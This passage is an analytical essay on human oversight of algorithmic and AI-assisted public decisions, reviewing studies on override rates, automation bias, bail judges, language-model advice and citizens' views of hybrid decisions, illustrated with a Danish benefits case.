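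These results do not prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Chanda and colleagues relied on the physicians' own ratings of whether a citation was supportive, given after they had seen the model's answer, rather than assigning supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians who were already persuaded by the answer may have read the passage more generously. Harder questions may also have made physicians less certain and the passages more difficult to judge. With only 23 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 35 per cent figure runs from 17 to 53 per cent.

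Parent A's caseworker, like the physicians, probably has difficulty telling a relevant source from one that settles the matter. A draft refusal may cite the right provision, section 42(1) of the Act on Social Services. That provision supports the statement that an illness must be serious, chronic or long-term, but not the statement that this child's illness is none of these. The presence of a citation is also less informative in legal drafts than it was in the experiment. The physicians became more sceptical when an answer lacked a supportive citation, but Danish law requires every written refusal to cite the provision applied, so the presence of a citation doesn't help the caseworker tell sound drafts from unsound ones.

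The physicians also had advantages that a caseworker may lack. They had committed to an answer before they saw the model's, so they knew when they were changing their minds. A caseworker who starts from a draft has no earlier answer to defend. The physicians could see the cited passages with the relevant sentences highlighted, while a caseworker who sees only a section number has to look up the text. The procedure also required the physicians to judge every passage, which a busy office might not.

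Other differences could make caseworkers more careful. The physicians answered questions about written cases in a session of 20 to 30 minutes, and no patient depended on the result. A caseworker is accountable for a real decision, which an appeal board may examine. She may also have applied the same few provisions for years, and so quickly recognise an invented one.

The percentages do not carry over to casework, because each medical question had one correct option. A caseworker can be right or wrong about whether a provision exists or what the hospital wrote. But if she thinks an illness is serious and the draft persuades her otherwise, there is no answer key to show whether she gave up a correct view or improved a poor one. An experiment with officials could measure how often a draft changed their minds, but a panel of lawyers would have to judge whether the change was for the better, and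 they might disagree.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

Authorities that want to show that their officials think for themselves often have just one figure to offer, the share of recommendations that officials override. A low rate fits an excellent system with an attentive official, but it also fits a poor system with an inattentive one. If *r* is the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the official corrects, and *m* the share of right ones that she changes by mistake, then:

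override rate = (1 − r) × c + r × m

The figures below are invented. Each office decides 1,000 cases, and the right answer in each is either to grant or to refuse.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones changed by mistake | Override rate | Wrong decisions issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 190 |
| C | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |

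Offices A and B report the same override rate, although A issues no wrong decisions and B issues 190. Officials in office C override ten times as often, but they do so at random, and nearly all their overrides reverse a correct recommendation. A supervisor who wanted more independence might still prefer C. Human oversight was also poorly targeted in an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited by Lee and colleagues, in which monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

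The 0.58 per cent in Poland would therefore prove nothing on its own. The Polish case looks like office B because the officials lacked time and feared their supervisors, and because a short questionnaire is unlikely to classify 994 people in every thousand correctly.

The override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice or the official's attention. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied caseworkers in St. Louis who assign homeless households to emergency shelters or to transitional housing, which is scarce. Departures from the usual assignment shifted towards whichever service had recent vacancies. They were also more frequent on Mondays and early in the financial year, possibly because of staffing and intake schedules. The researchers reconstructed the usual rule from past decisions, so the caseworkers were not overriding a machine's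 advice. But an authority that compared its override rates from month to month could mistake a change in capacity for a change in judgement.

Pokharel and colleagues also offer a model of why a conscientious official might let a poor recommendation stand. They assume that she can override only a limited number of times, for example because places are scarce or managers become impatient. Each override then has a price, which is the chance to use it on a later case. With two cases left and one override, she should use it now only if the benefit is at least

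(1 − p) × average benefit when an override would help

where *p* is the probability that the recommendation in the last case will need no correction. Suppose *p* is one half and a useful override is worth 10 points of welfare on average. The threshold is then 5. If overriding today's recommendation would gain only 4 points, she confirms it, although she knows it is not the best outcome.

This is a sensible way to distribute scarce housing. It would be indefensible in Parent A's case, because someone who meets the statutory conditions is entitled to compensation no matter how many other refusals the caseworker has reversed that month. But if each override requires a conversation with her manager, the caseworker may start to ration them anyway. The municipality would see a low override rate and could not tell that she had disagreed with the system much more often.

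A more informative question is whether officials override wrong recommendations more often than right ones. In Allegheny County, staff rejected 34 per cent of all mandatory labels they saw, but 43 per cent of those that the system displayed by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues could make this comparison only because they could recalculate the scores after the fault was discovered. Without the recalculation, the county would have known the overall rejection rate, but not whether staff rejected mistaken labels more often than correct ones.

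## Are decisions better when a human and a machine make them together?

An official can override wrong recommendations far more often than right ones and still make the results worse, because a good system gives her many more right ones to spoil. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant Parent A's application, the result depends on three shares:

- *e*, the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong;
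- *d*, the share of its errors that the official corrects;
- *f*, the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides.

The errors that remain are the ones she misses and the ones she adds:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the machine errs in 10 per cent of cases and the official corrects 30 per cent of its errors. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 30 of the 100 wrong outputs and misses 70. If she also overrides 2 per cent of the 900 correct outputs, she adds 18 errors, and the final error rate is 8.8 per cent. If she overrides 5 per cent, she adds 45 errors, and the rate is 11.5 per cent, which is higher than the 10 per cent the municipality would have had by issuing the machine's decisions without review.

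The review breaks even when the final error rate equals *e*:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f = e

f = ed / (1 − e) = (0.1 × 0.3) / 0.9 ≈ 3.3%

Review reduces errors only if more than half of the official's overrides are right. If she spoils 2 per cent of the machine's correct outputs, 30 of her 48 overrides are right, but at 5 per cent only 30 of 75 are. The share she can spoil without increasing total errors shrinks as the machine improves. If it erred in only 2 per cent of cases and she still corrected 30 per cent of its errors, that share would be about 0.6 per cent, or one in 160.

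The formula counts all errors equally, which may not be right for benefits decisions. Suppose the machine's 100 errors are 50 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful grants. The official corrects 30 of the wrongful refusals but also turns 45 correct refusals into grants. Total errors rise to 115, but wrongful refusals fall from 50 to 20. Her review was worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful grant, which statistics cannot settle.

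### Better than the human, worse than the machine

An error rate of 11.5 per cent may still be an improvement if the municipality's officials would get 20 per cent of cases wrong without the machine. Researchers therefore use two benchmarks. They speak of augmentation when the human and the machine together do better than the human alone, and of synergy when the two together do better than either alone.

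Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation. A g of 0.5 thus means a gap of half a standard deviation. The combinations did clearly better than humans alone (g = 0.64), but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

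| Combination compared with the better of the two | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better than machine | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Machine better than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the machine alone 73 per cent, and people with the machine's advice 69 per cent. By the formula above, people must have rejected at least 5 per cent of the machine's correct answers. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the machine alone 73 per cent, and people with the machine's advice 90 per cent, so people must have corrected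 at least 63 per cent of the machine's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review helps a municipality most where its officials already outperform the system.

Deciding whether an illness is serious is a choice between options, and writing the refusal letter is creating content. The gain for content creation in the table could be due to chance, so the table is only weak evidence for giving the letter to the machine and the decision to the official.

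In October 2026, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covered only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Humans with AI again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Results were better when the human and the machine handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation. Explanations were associated with larger gains over humans working alone, whereas the earlier analysis had found no significant effect. The findings warrant some caution because AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

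Both analyses also slightly understate how well the combinations perform, because they compare each one with whichever of the human or the machine scored higher in the experiment, even if it did so only by luck. A public authority often cannot lawfully use the machine alone anyway. For such an authority, the gain over unaided officials is a reason to introduce a tool, while the shortfall against the machine indicates how much accuracy may be lost because a human must decide.

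### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Most of these experiments took place outside real institutions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 real bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The judges overrode about 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

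It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how defendants with a given score would have behaved if the court had released all of them, by extending the trend from strict judges to lenient ones. They could then calculate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge. They held the release rate constant because a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct, even if she is just as good at judging which defendants are likely to misbehave.

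On this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have done, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges chose no better than at random. The later journal article by Angelova and colleagues also gives the 90 and 10 per cent figures.

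The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups of judges had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but the successful ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

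The less successful judges also relied too heavily on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release was newly charged with a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk people in other cases. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence on the judges' reasoning suggestive. It still implies that "use your own judgement" is poor advice without guidance on which facts deserve weight.

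These judges had little chance to learn from the defendants. They generally decided before the hearing, based on the report. The hearing was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked no questions. The study therefore measures what judges add to an algorithm when they work from a written report. A caseworker who has talked to Parent A about the nights might add more, but the study did not test that.

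### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that tested whether a recommendation helps judges. In 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined whether the judge saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool based on age and criminal history. The tool recommended either release without a deposit or cash bail.

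Random assignment solves part of the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people in each group would behave well after release. If the judge releases 620 of those 800 with the advice and 600 without it, the advice reduces needless bail orders from 200 to 180. Researchers can calculate this change without knowing how any one person would have behaved.

In the trial, the tool's advice influenced the judge but did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when the judge could not see it, and in 75.5 per cent when the judge could. The tool alone would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the same data and told to decide as a judge.

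This need not contradict the study of the 62 judges, most of whom did worse than the algorithm, because Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin tool at its own, stricter cut-off. Among the cases in which the judge saw no advice, the tool recommended cash bail in 36 per cent and the judge imposed it in 25 per cent. A stricter decision-maker will usually impose more needless bail, even if it ranks people by risk just as well. A judge may therefore be right to release more people than a tool recommends but still be poor at choosing whom to release.

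The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge over the tool if one needless bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing one person who then failed to appear. For new violent crime, a ratio of 0.35 was enough. Below these ratios the result was unclear, and the data did not favour the tool at any ratio the researchers tried.

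These data are interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Results in the wider literature are similarly unimpressive. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial decisions and sentences.

### How a model's analysis changes people's answers

Language models can change more minds than a risk score does. For *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answers.

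Across 939 answers, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. The models themselves were right in 65 per cent of these trials, so the participants again did better than they had alone but worse than the machine. Averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Model's accuracy | Wrong answer changed to right | Right answer changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
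| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT version) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |

The last two columns give shares of all trials with that model. On average across the eight models tested, participants abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 2.8 per cent of trials. In an office with 4,000 cases a year, that rate would mean about 112 people receiving a wrong decision because the official abandoned a right one after reading the machine's analysis. Far more people would benefit if the office used one of the stronger models, but their gains would not compensate those who received a wrong decision.

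Participants also ignored a lot of good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the right one in only 36.4 per cent of trials. This resembles the hotel reviews more than the birds, in that people who are weak at a task struggle to recognise the better answer. Automation bias therefore explains only part of the gap between the model's accuracy and that of the participants who used it.

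Cheng and colleagues argue that a model's wording can mislead people even when its facts are accurate. In one example, a participant gave up a correct answer after the model's analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss in a patient who reported hearing well. The participants' own explanations are limited evidence for this claim, because people may not know what changed their minds and the analyses differed in substance as well as tone. Nobody verified the participants' training, and they got more than half of the questions wrong at first, so they may have resisted bad advice less well than experienced officials would.

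### What language models get right in casework

Caseworkers often have to compare people with different kinds of needs. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested whether language models could rank homeless households in St. Louis by vulnerability. They used real questionnaires from single adults, families and young people. Because the data were confidential, they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat, on their own computers. Each model compared pairs of households, and an algorithm combined its choices into a ranking.

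When the researchers repeated the procedure with the same model and the same files, the order changed drastically. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Depending on the group, the correlation between the two runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.25 for Llama and from 0.03 to 0.48 for DeepSeek. A household near the top of the list in one run could be far down in the next.

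The rankings also barely correlated with the two official scoring systems (between −0.20 and 0.22). This is weaker evidence against the models than their instability, since critics consider one of those systems biased and too simple, and neither system predicted well which households received intensive help. The instability is a fault however good the official scores are, because no theory of vulnerability justifies giving the same file a different answer on a second attempt.

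Pokharel and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, only on a simpler task with ten published pairs of household profiles, not on the real questionnaires. These models chose fairly consistently when given the same pair again, and resembled members of the public in how they set priorities. Their better consistency may be due to the easier task as well as their size.

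Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that feared it was supervising some families for too long. They used the language model Llama 3.1 and BERTopic, a program that groups texts by subject, to find out whether case notes showed progress towards the goals in a family's service plan. The tools could identify progress or a departure from the plan, which might help a caseworker notice that nobody had followed up on a goal. But the tools failed to detect cases that depended on discretionary judgements requiring social work training, which were the cases where staff would have wanted help.

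One plan in the study, for example, set the goal that a child should live with parents who "demonstrate healthy conflict resolution". A model can find every note that mentions an argument or an anger-management course. It is harder to judge whether the parents now resolve conflicts in a healthy way, since a month with no conflict in the notes may mean that things have improved or that the family has stopped talking. In Parent A's case, a similar tool could reliably flag that a new hospital statement had arrived, and the caseworker would judge whether the illness is now serious.

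Neither study tested models from 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone has since repeated the tests with newer models. Newer models would probably rank households more consistently, but that is not enough, because a model can give the same poor answer every time, and the failures in Canada concerned professional judgement as well as the ability to read a file.

### When there is no agreed right answer

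The formula for the final error rate assumes that someone can tell which decisions are wrong. Bail fits this assumption unusually well, because the law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied gave judges one narrow aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. The researchers note that their method is hard to apply to sentencing or university admissions, where decision-makers may pursue several aims at once.

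Homelessness services have at least two aims. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and colleagues point out that policy tells caseworkers to put the most vulnerable household first, while their superiors often judge them by whether households stay housed. The household in greatest need may not be the one that would benefit most. Suppose the system recommends the only available place for the more vulnerable household, and the caseworker gives it to another that is more likely to stay housed. If the aim is to help the most vulnerable, her override replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong decision and increases *f*. The same override corrects an error and increases *d* if the aim is the greatest benefit. Someone therefore has to choose the aim before the data can be used to tell whether the override was a mistake or a correction.

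The word "serious" creates the same difficulty in Parent A's case. Suppose two experienced officials disagree about 20 of 100 borderline applications. A machine that always agrees with the first official has an error rate of zero by her standard and 20 per cent by her colleague's. The municipality could treat the appeal board's rulings as correct, which is sensible where the board has settled a question. But if doctors have begun to diagnose a new illness, the first official who recognises it may be judged wrong on the basis of rulings on older cases.

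Appeals also reveal only some of the errors. Parents who accept a wrongful refusal never appear in the appeal statistics, and parents who are wrongly paid have no reason to complain. Officials therefore get little feedback to help them improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) explains that people can learn to assess their own accuracy, and that of a machine, if they find out the correct answer after each case. A caseworker may wait months for an appeal ruling, and most of her decisions will never receive one.

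### Correct decisions without reasons or a hearing

If a machine gets plain facts such as the child's age right more often than a tired official, the municipality should use it, since a household can lose its income because of a wrong fact. But an error rate measures only whether the result was right. A correct refusal therefore counts as a success even if the letter gives no reasons and nobody read Parent A's account of the nights.

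Parent A's rights to reasons and a hearing do not depend on whether the refusal is correct, and neither does the demand for individual justice. Even the bail judges who did better than the algorithm by the study's measure worked in a court where judges generally decided before the defendant had said anything, so a defendant's explanation would usually have come too late.

A hearing often makes decisions more accurate, but it can also introduce errors, for instance if a caseworker takes pity on an applicant who doesn't qualify and pays them anyway. A municipality that measured only errors might then conclude that it should stop listening to applicants.

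## Do the people affected see hybrid decisions as fair?

A municipality that wants to know whether applicants feel listened to has to ask them, and the results depend heavily on what it asks. Surveys often merge accepting an outcome, trusting an authority and feeling respected into a single score for "fairness" or "legitimacy", but a person can hold one of these attitudes without the others. Parent A might accept the refusal because the hospital's prognosis is clear, yet distrust the municipality after years of bad experiences with it. Or Parent A might trust the municipality in general but feel insulted that nobody read the account of the nights.

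Aoki, a public policy scholar in Tokyo, designed an online experiment about trust. Its hypothesis, reported in the University of Tokyo's *青木尚美准教授の研究論文が学術誌『Computers in Human Behavior』に掲載されました* (2020), is that people's trust in an AI system used for public services depends on whether they receive an assurance that humans are still involved. But a municipality can give that assurance whether the caseworker spends an hour or a minute on the file.

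### Politicians who debate and politicians who sign

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, compared human, hybrid and automated decisions in one experiment. In April 2019 they asked 572 people in Germany about the EU's annual budget, which is a political decision and a long way from a benefit claim. Each participant read one of three accounts:

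- Human: the European Commission drafts the budget, and the member states and the European Parliament negotiate and adapt it.
- Hybrid: an AI system calculates the draft, and the politicians then debate, negotiate and adapt it.
- Automated: an AI system calculates the budget, auditors check it, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner receive it for signature.

All participants saw the same pie chart of spending, so only the procedure varied. The table shows how much each score, on a five-point scale, differed from the score for the human procedure.

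| Judgement | Hybrid | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens could take part and be heard | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| The process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| I accept the decision and agree with it | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| The budget will achieve its goals | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.22 |

Participants accepted the hybrid budget about as readily as the human one but thought that citizens had less say in it, a difference that asking only about acceptance would not have revealed. Perceived fairness did not differ significantly between the two, but the reported p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.26 to 0.12, so perceived fairness may have fallen as much as perceived participation did.

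Politicians also signed the "automated" budget, but it still scored lowest on every measure. People apparently distinguish between politicians who can change a proposal and politicians who only sign it, at least when someone describes the difference. However, the automated version also left out the elected Parliament, which may partly explain its low scores. Parent A has less information than these participants, because a refusal letter normally doesn't describe what the caseworker did before signing it.

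The participants were volunteers and better educated than the German population. They answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so they probably pictured an AI system quite differently than people do today.

### Permits for foreigners, residents and carers

Applications for permits are much closer to Parent A's case. Horvath, James and colleagues surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019 for *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023). Participants repeatedly chose between two systems for processing applications, which varied at random in features such as accuracy, cost, the right to appeal and the share of the decision made by an algorithm, from 25 to 100 per cent. Everyone first chose between systems for work visas. Half then chose between systems for parking permits based on location, which left officials little discretion. The other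 half chose between systems for parking permits based on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a great deal of discretion.

For visas and location-based permits, people were more likely to choose a system in which humans made 75 per cent of the decision than one in which they made none. But for permits based on need and caring responsibilities, they preferred to limit the human share to 25 per cent. This is evidence against the assumption that citizens want more human judgement where the law leaves more room for it. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* relates the finding to concern about human bias. This gives some support to Huq's suggestion that some applicants would rather deal with a machine than a powerful stranger.

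Parking may also be a special case. Spaces are scarce, so an official who is generous to one carer may leave another without a permit. Parent A's compensation doesn't involve that trade-off. The participants were choosing a system for applicants in general, and an applicant with unusual circumstances might choose differently.

Participants rated fairness separately, and these ratings hardly changed. A human share of 75 per cent raised them slightly for visas but had no detectable effect for parking. Accuracy and cost influenced people's choices more than human involvement did. Horvath and colleagues had also expected a larger human share to make up for other defects, such as an inaccurate algorithm or the lack of an appeal, but they found little evidence of this.

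The study's design limits what it can show. Every system included an algorithm, so nobody could choose a purely human procedure. The figure "75 per cent" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that an official does most of the work in each case, or that she decides three cases in four and the algorithm decides the rest alone.

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports three later British studies in which respondents also preferred AI in a supporting role. They thought it added less legitimacy to a decision than human decision-makers did, and considered it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. Parent A's case may not be of that kind, because how much illness a family should bear at its own expense is partly a political question.

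### More trust, less control

A faster, cheaper office can win people's trust and still leave them feeling powerless. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,198 people in the UK. Each participant read one description each of a tax office, a welfare office and a court deciding on bail. In some descriptions officials did the work, some described an AI system and its various benefits, and the rest also included a paragraph about a problem with the AI system.

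When people read only about the benefits of AI, their trust in government was 3.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.21 when they read about officials. But their sense of having lost control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50. When the text also described a problem, trust fell to about half a point below the level for officials, and the sense of lost control rose to around 5.4.

The welfare version of one problem describes the one-minute confirmation almost exactly. Officially, a human supervisor has to approve every decision, but after staff cuts the remaining officers approve most of them without meaningful review. Refused applicants must go through an AI-based appeal before they reach a human. Adding this description to a text that mentioned only benefits cut trust by about 0.9 points. Compared with the welfare office run by officials, trust was only 0.2 points lower, which could be due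 to chance, but the sense of lost control was more than a point higher. Anyone who measured only trust might have concluded that approval without meaningful review did little harm.

The wording of the texts and questions probably explains part of these results. In the welfare text, officials take four to six weeks and make mistakes, while the AI system often approves simple claims within a day. One of the two trust questions is whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so participants who believed the text had a reason to agree. Similarly, the tax text describes decisions by "an anonymous machine", and a question about control mentions "anonymous forces". The welfare paragraph also combines nominal approval with obstacles to appeal, so the experiment can't show which people minded more.

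Wuttke and colleagues call the wider danger "failure by success", in which an authority introduces AI, gains trust through faster service, extends the system, and loses that trust when people learn how it works. Their experiment imitates this sequence by giving different people different information on a single day, so it does not show whether trust in a real authority would follow the same course. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal makes that prediction plausible.

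### Reasons and conversation

People also judge a decision by the explanation they receive. Henning and Langenbach (2024) start from the finding that people often see automated legal decisions as less fair than human ones. Using data from 4,250 participants and three scenarios of public decision-making, they conclude in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes decisions seem fairer. This supports the duty to give reasons, but if a score settles the outcome and a language model adds reasons afterwards, the decision may seem just as fair to Parent A as if those reasons were true.

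Most of these experiments asked people to read a description, but in *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), 43 participants used a self-service kiosk. They used it for a routine identity card renewal and a discretionary application for social housing, which had more at stake. The kiosk was a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person produces at least some of the machine's apparent behaviour. For some participants the AI system decided alone, for others it decided under human supervision, and for the rest a human decided with its advice.

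The measurements showed no significant effect of the arrangement or the stakes, but with only about 14 people in each arrangement, this is weak evidence that there was none. Groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is roughly 1.1 standard deviations or larger, and the gain in trust that Wuttke and colleagues measured was about a third of a standard deviation.

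In the interviews, participants valued human involvement but wanted the oversight to be more than symbolic. They wanted a dialogue before the decision, so that it would take account of their circumstances, and another afterwards to make an appeal easier. The first dialogue presumably matters more for housing than for an identity card, because few personal circumstances affect whether someone gets a new card. An appeal may be useful in both cases, since a wrong database entry can block even a routine renewal.

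These wishes come closest to what Parent A means by respect. The budget experiment's questions about being heard touched on it, but they were about citizens in general. No participants in the budget, permit or trust experiments had lost anything, so their answers can't show how a person feels after a real refusal. A parent who has just lost an income may care much more about who read the file than someone comparing parking systems in an online survey does.

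The experiments on budgets, permits and kiosks varied how much the human does but not who the human is, so they don't show whether the reviewer's role affects how fair people find the decision. Parent A may well care whether the reviewer knows anything about childhood illness, and whether the reviewer can grant the compensation or only send the case back. The statement "a human reviewed your case" could describe an hour's review by a specialist or a minute's review by a temporary employee.

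Existing trust in the authority can also make hybrid decisions acceptable. *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services* describes interviews with 20 people in Norway who saw a prototype of an AI-supported welfare service. They were generally positive, partly because humans remained in the loop and the process was transparent, but also because they already trusted their government. Human involvement and transparency might achieve little in a country where people distrust the benefits office.

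### When perceived and actual protection diverge

An authority that overstates its officials' role could gain acceptance without improving its decisions. Participants in the permit survey saw the officials' role only as a percentage they could not check, yet in two of the three tasks they responded more favourably when it was higher. There is little direct evidence that a human whose role is purely nominal raises trust, and the low scores for the signed EU budget suggest that people are less impressed by a human who only signs, provided they know this.

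Misplaced trust can also leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose a municipality wrongly refuses money to 100 families a year, and 50 of them appeal and win, while the other 50 go without. The municipality then adds a line to its letters saying that an experienced caseworker has reviewed the case, but changes nothing else. This reassures some families, so only 30 appeal and win, and 70 go without. The municipality's satisfaction scores may rise and it loses fewer appeals, so its managers could easily conclude that its decisions have improved. These figures are invented, and the experiments did not measure whether people would appeal.

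The opposite mistake is to reject a sound decision because a machine drafted it. In the budget experiment, acceptance fell by a third of a point although the spending was identical. Parent A might dismiss a correct account of the hospital's prognosis after learning that a language model wrote it, and spend weeks on an appeal that cannot succeed. Worse, a parent who does qualify might never apply. Many authorities will be unable to avoid these problems by concealing the machine's role, because the EU's AI Act will require them to disclose it.

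Misplaced distrust is usually easier to correct than misplaced trust, at least once someone has applied. A needless appeal takes an official some hours, but it ensures that a person reviews the file, whereas nobody notices when a wrongly refused family doesn't appeal. Distrust can also be justified. If the caseworker confirmed the score within a minute, Parent A is right to suspect that nobody considered the nights, and a letter that removed this suspicion would leave Parent A worse informed.

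## How can an authority make the human's part real, and check that it is?

If the municipality tells Parent A that a caseworker reviewed the application, it should be able to prove that the caseworker did more than click a button. Lawmakers have mostly assumed that human reviewers will do more than that. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed the official's discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human input. None required an authority to test, before adopting a system, whether people could oversee it.

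Green's more serious charge is that such policies can do harm. An authority that would never let a doubtful system decide alone may buy it anyway, because an official will catch the mistakes. When the official misses one, the authority blames her. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

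The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on human discretion in a similar way in *State v Loomis* (2016). It let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without it. Green finds this circular, because a score that may not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it. Likewise, the municipality has wasted its money on Parent A's 30 per cent unless the figure influences the caseworker, in which case the municipality has to defend that influence.

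Green would therefore make the authority justify the system first, in a written report. The authority would have to rule out uses that no degree of accuracy could make acceptable, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. A trustworthy program could largely take over checking the child's age. People would decide alone whether an illness is "serious", unless tests showed that the system improved their decisions. Those tests would start with laypeople in a laboratory, move on to practitioners, and continue as monitoring once the system was in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the authority could use the system. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

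Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms now looks too sweeping. He mentions the Allegheny County staff who caught many wrong scores, but treats them as an exception, and the later admissions experiment found no strong deference either. His rule about the burden of proof still holds, because results differ so much between offices that a municipality can't assume its own caseworkers will resemble Allegheny's. A small municipality could hardly run a laboratory trial alone, but several that buy the same tool could share one.

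Better oversight also can't fix a bad policy. If the municipality defines "serious" too strictly, a more attentive caseworker will apply the wrong definition more accurately.

### What is the human there to do?

Nobody can test whether oversight works without knowing what it is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human. Some have little to do with the quality of decisions, such as preserving jobs or showing that somebody has done something about the risks. Four matter most to Parent A:

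- To correct errors, the official must be able to change the outcome, and needs evidence that the system lacks or has misread.
- To give reasons, she must understand what led to the outcome. Crootof and colleagues think she need not be able to change it.
- To protect dignity, she must give Parent A a chance to be heard. The best person for this may be a patient listener who is poor at spotting invented provisions.
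- To bear responsibility fairly, she needs the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

The second point is doubtful under Danish law. If reasons must state what led to the decision, an official who couldn't have decided otherwise can only pass on somebody else's reasons.

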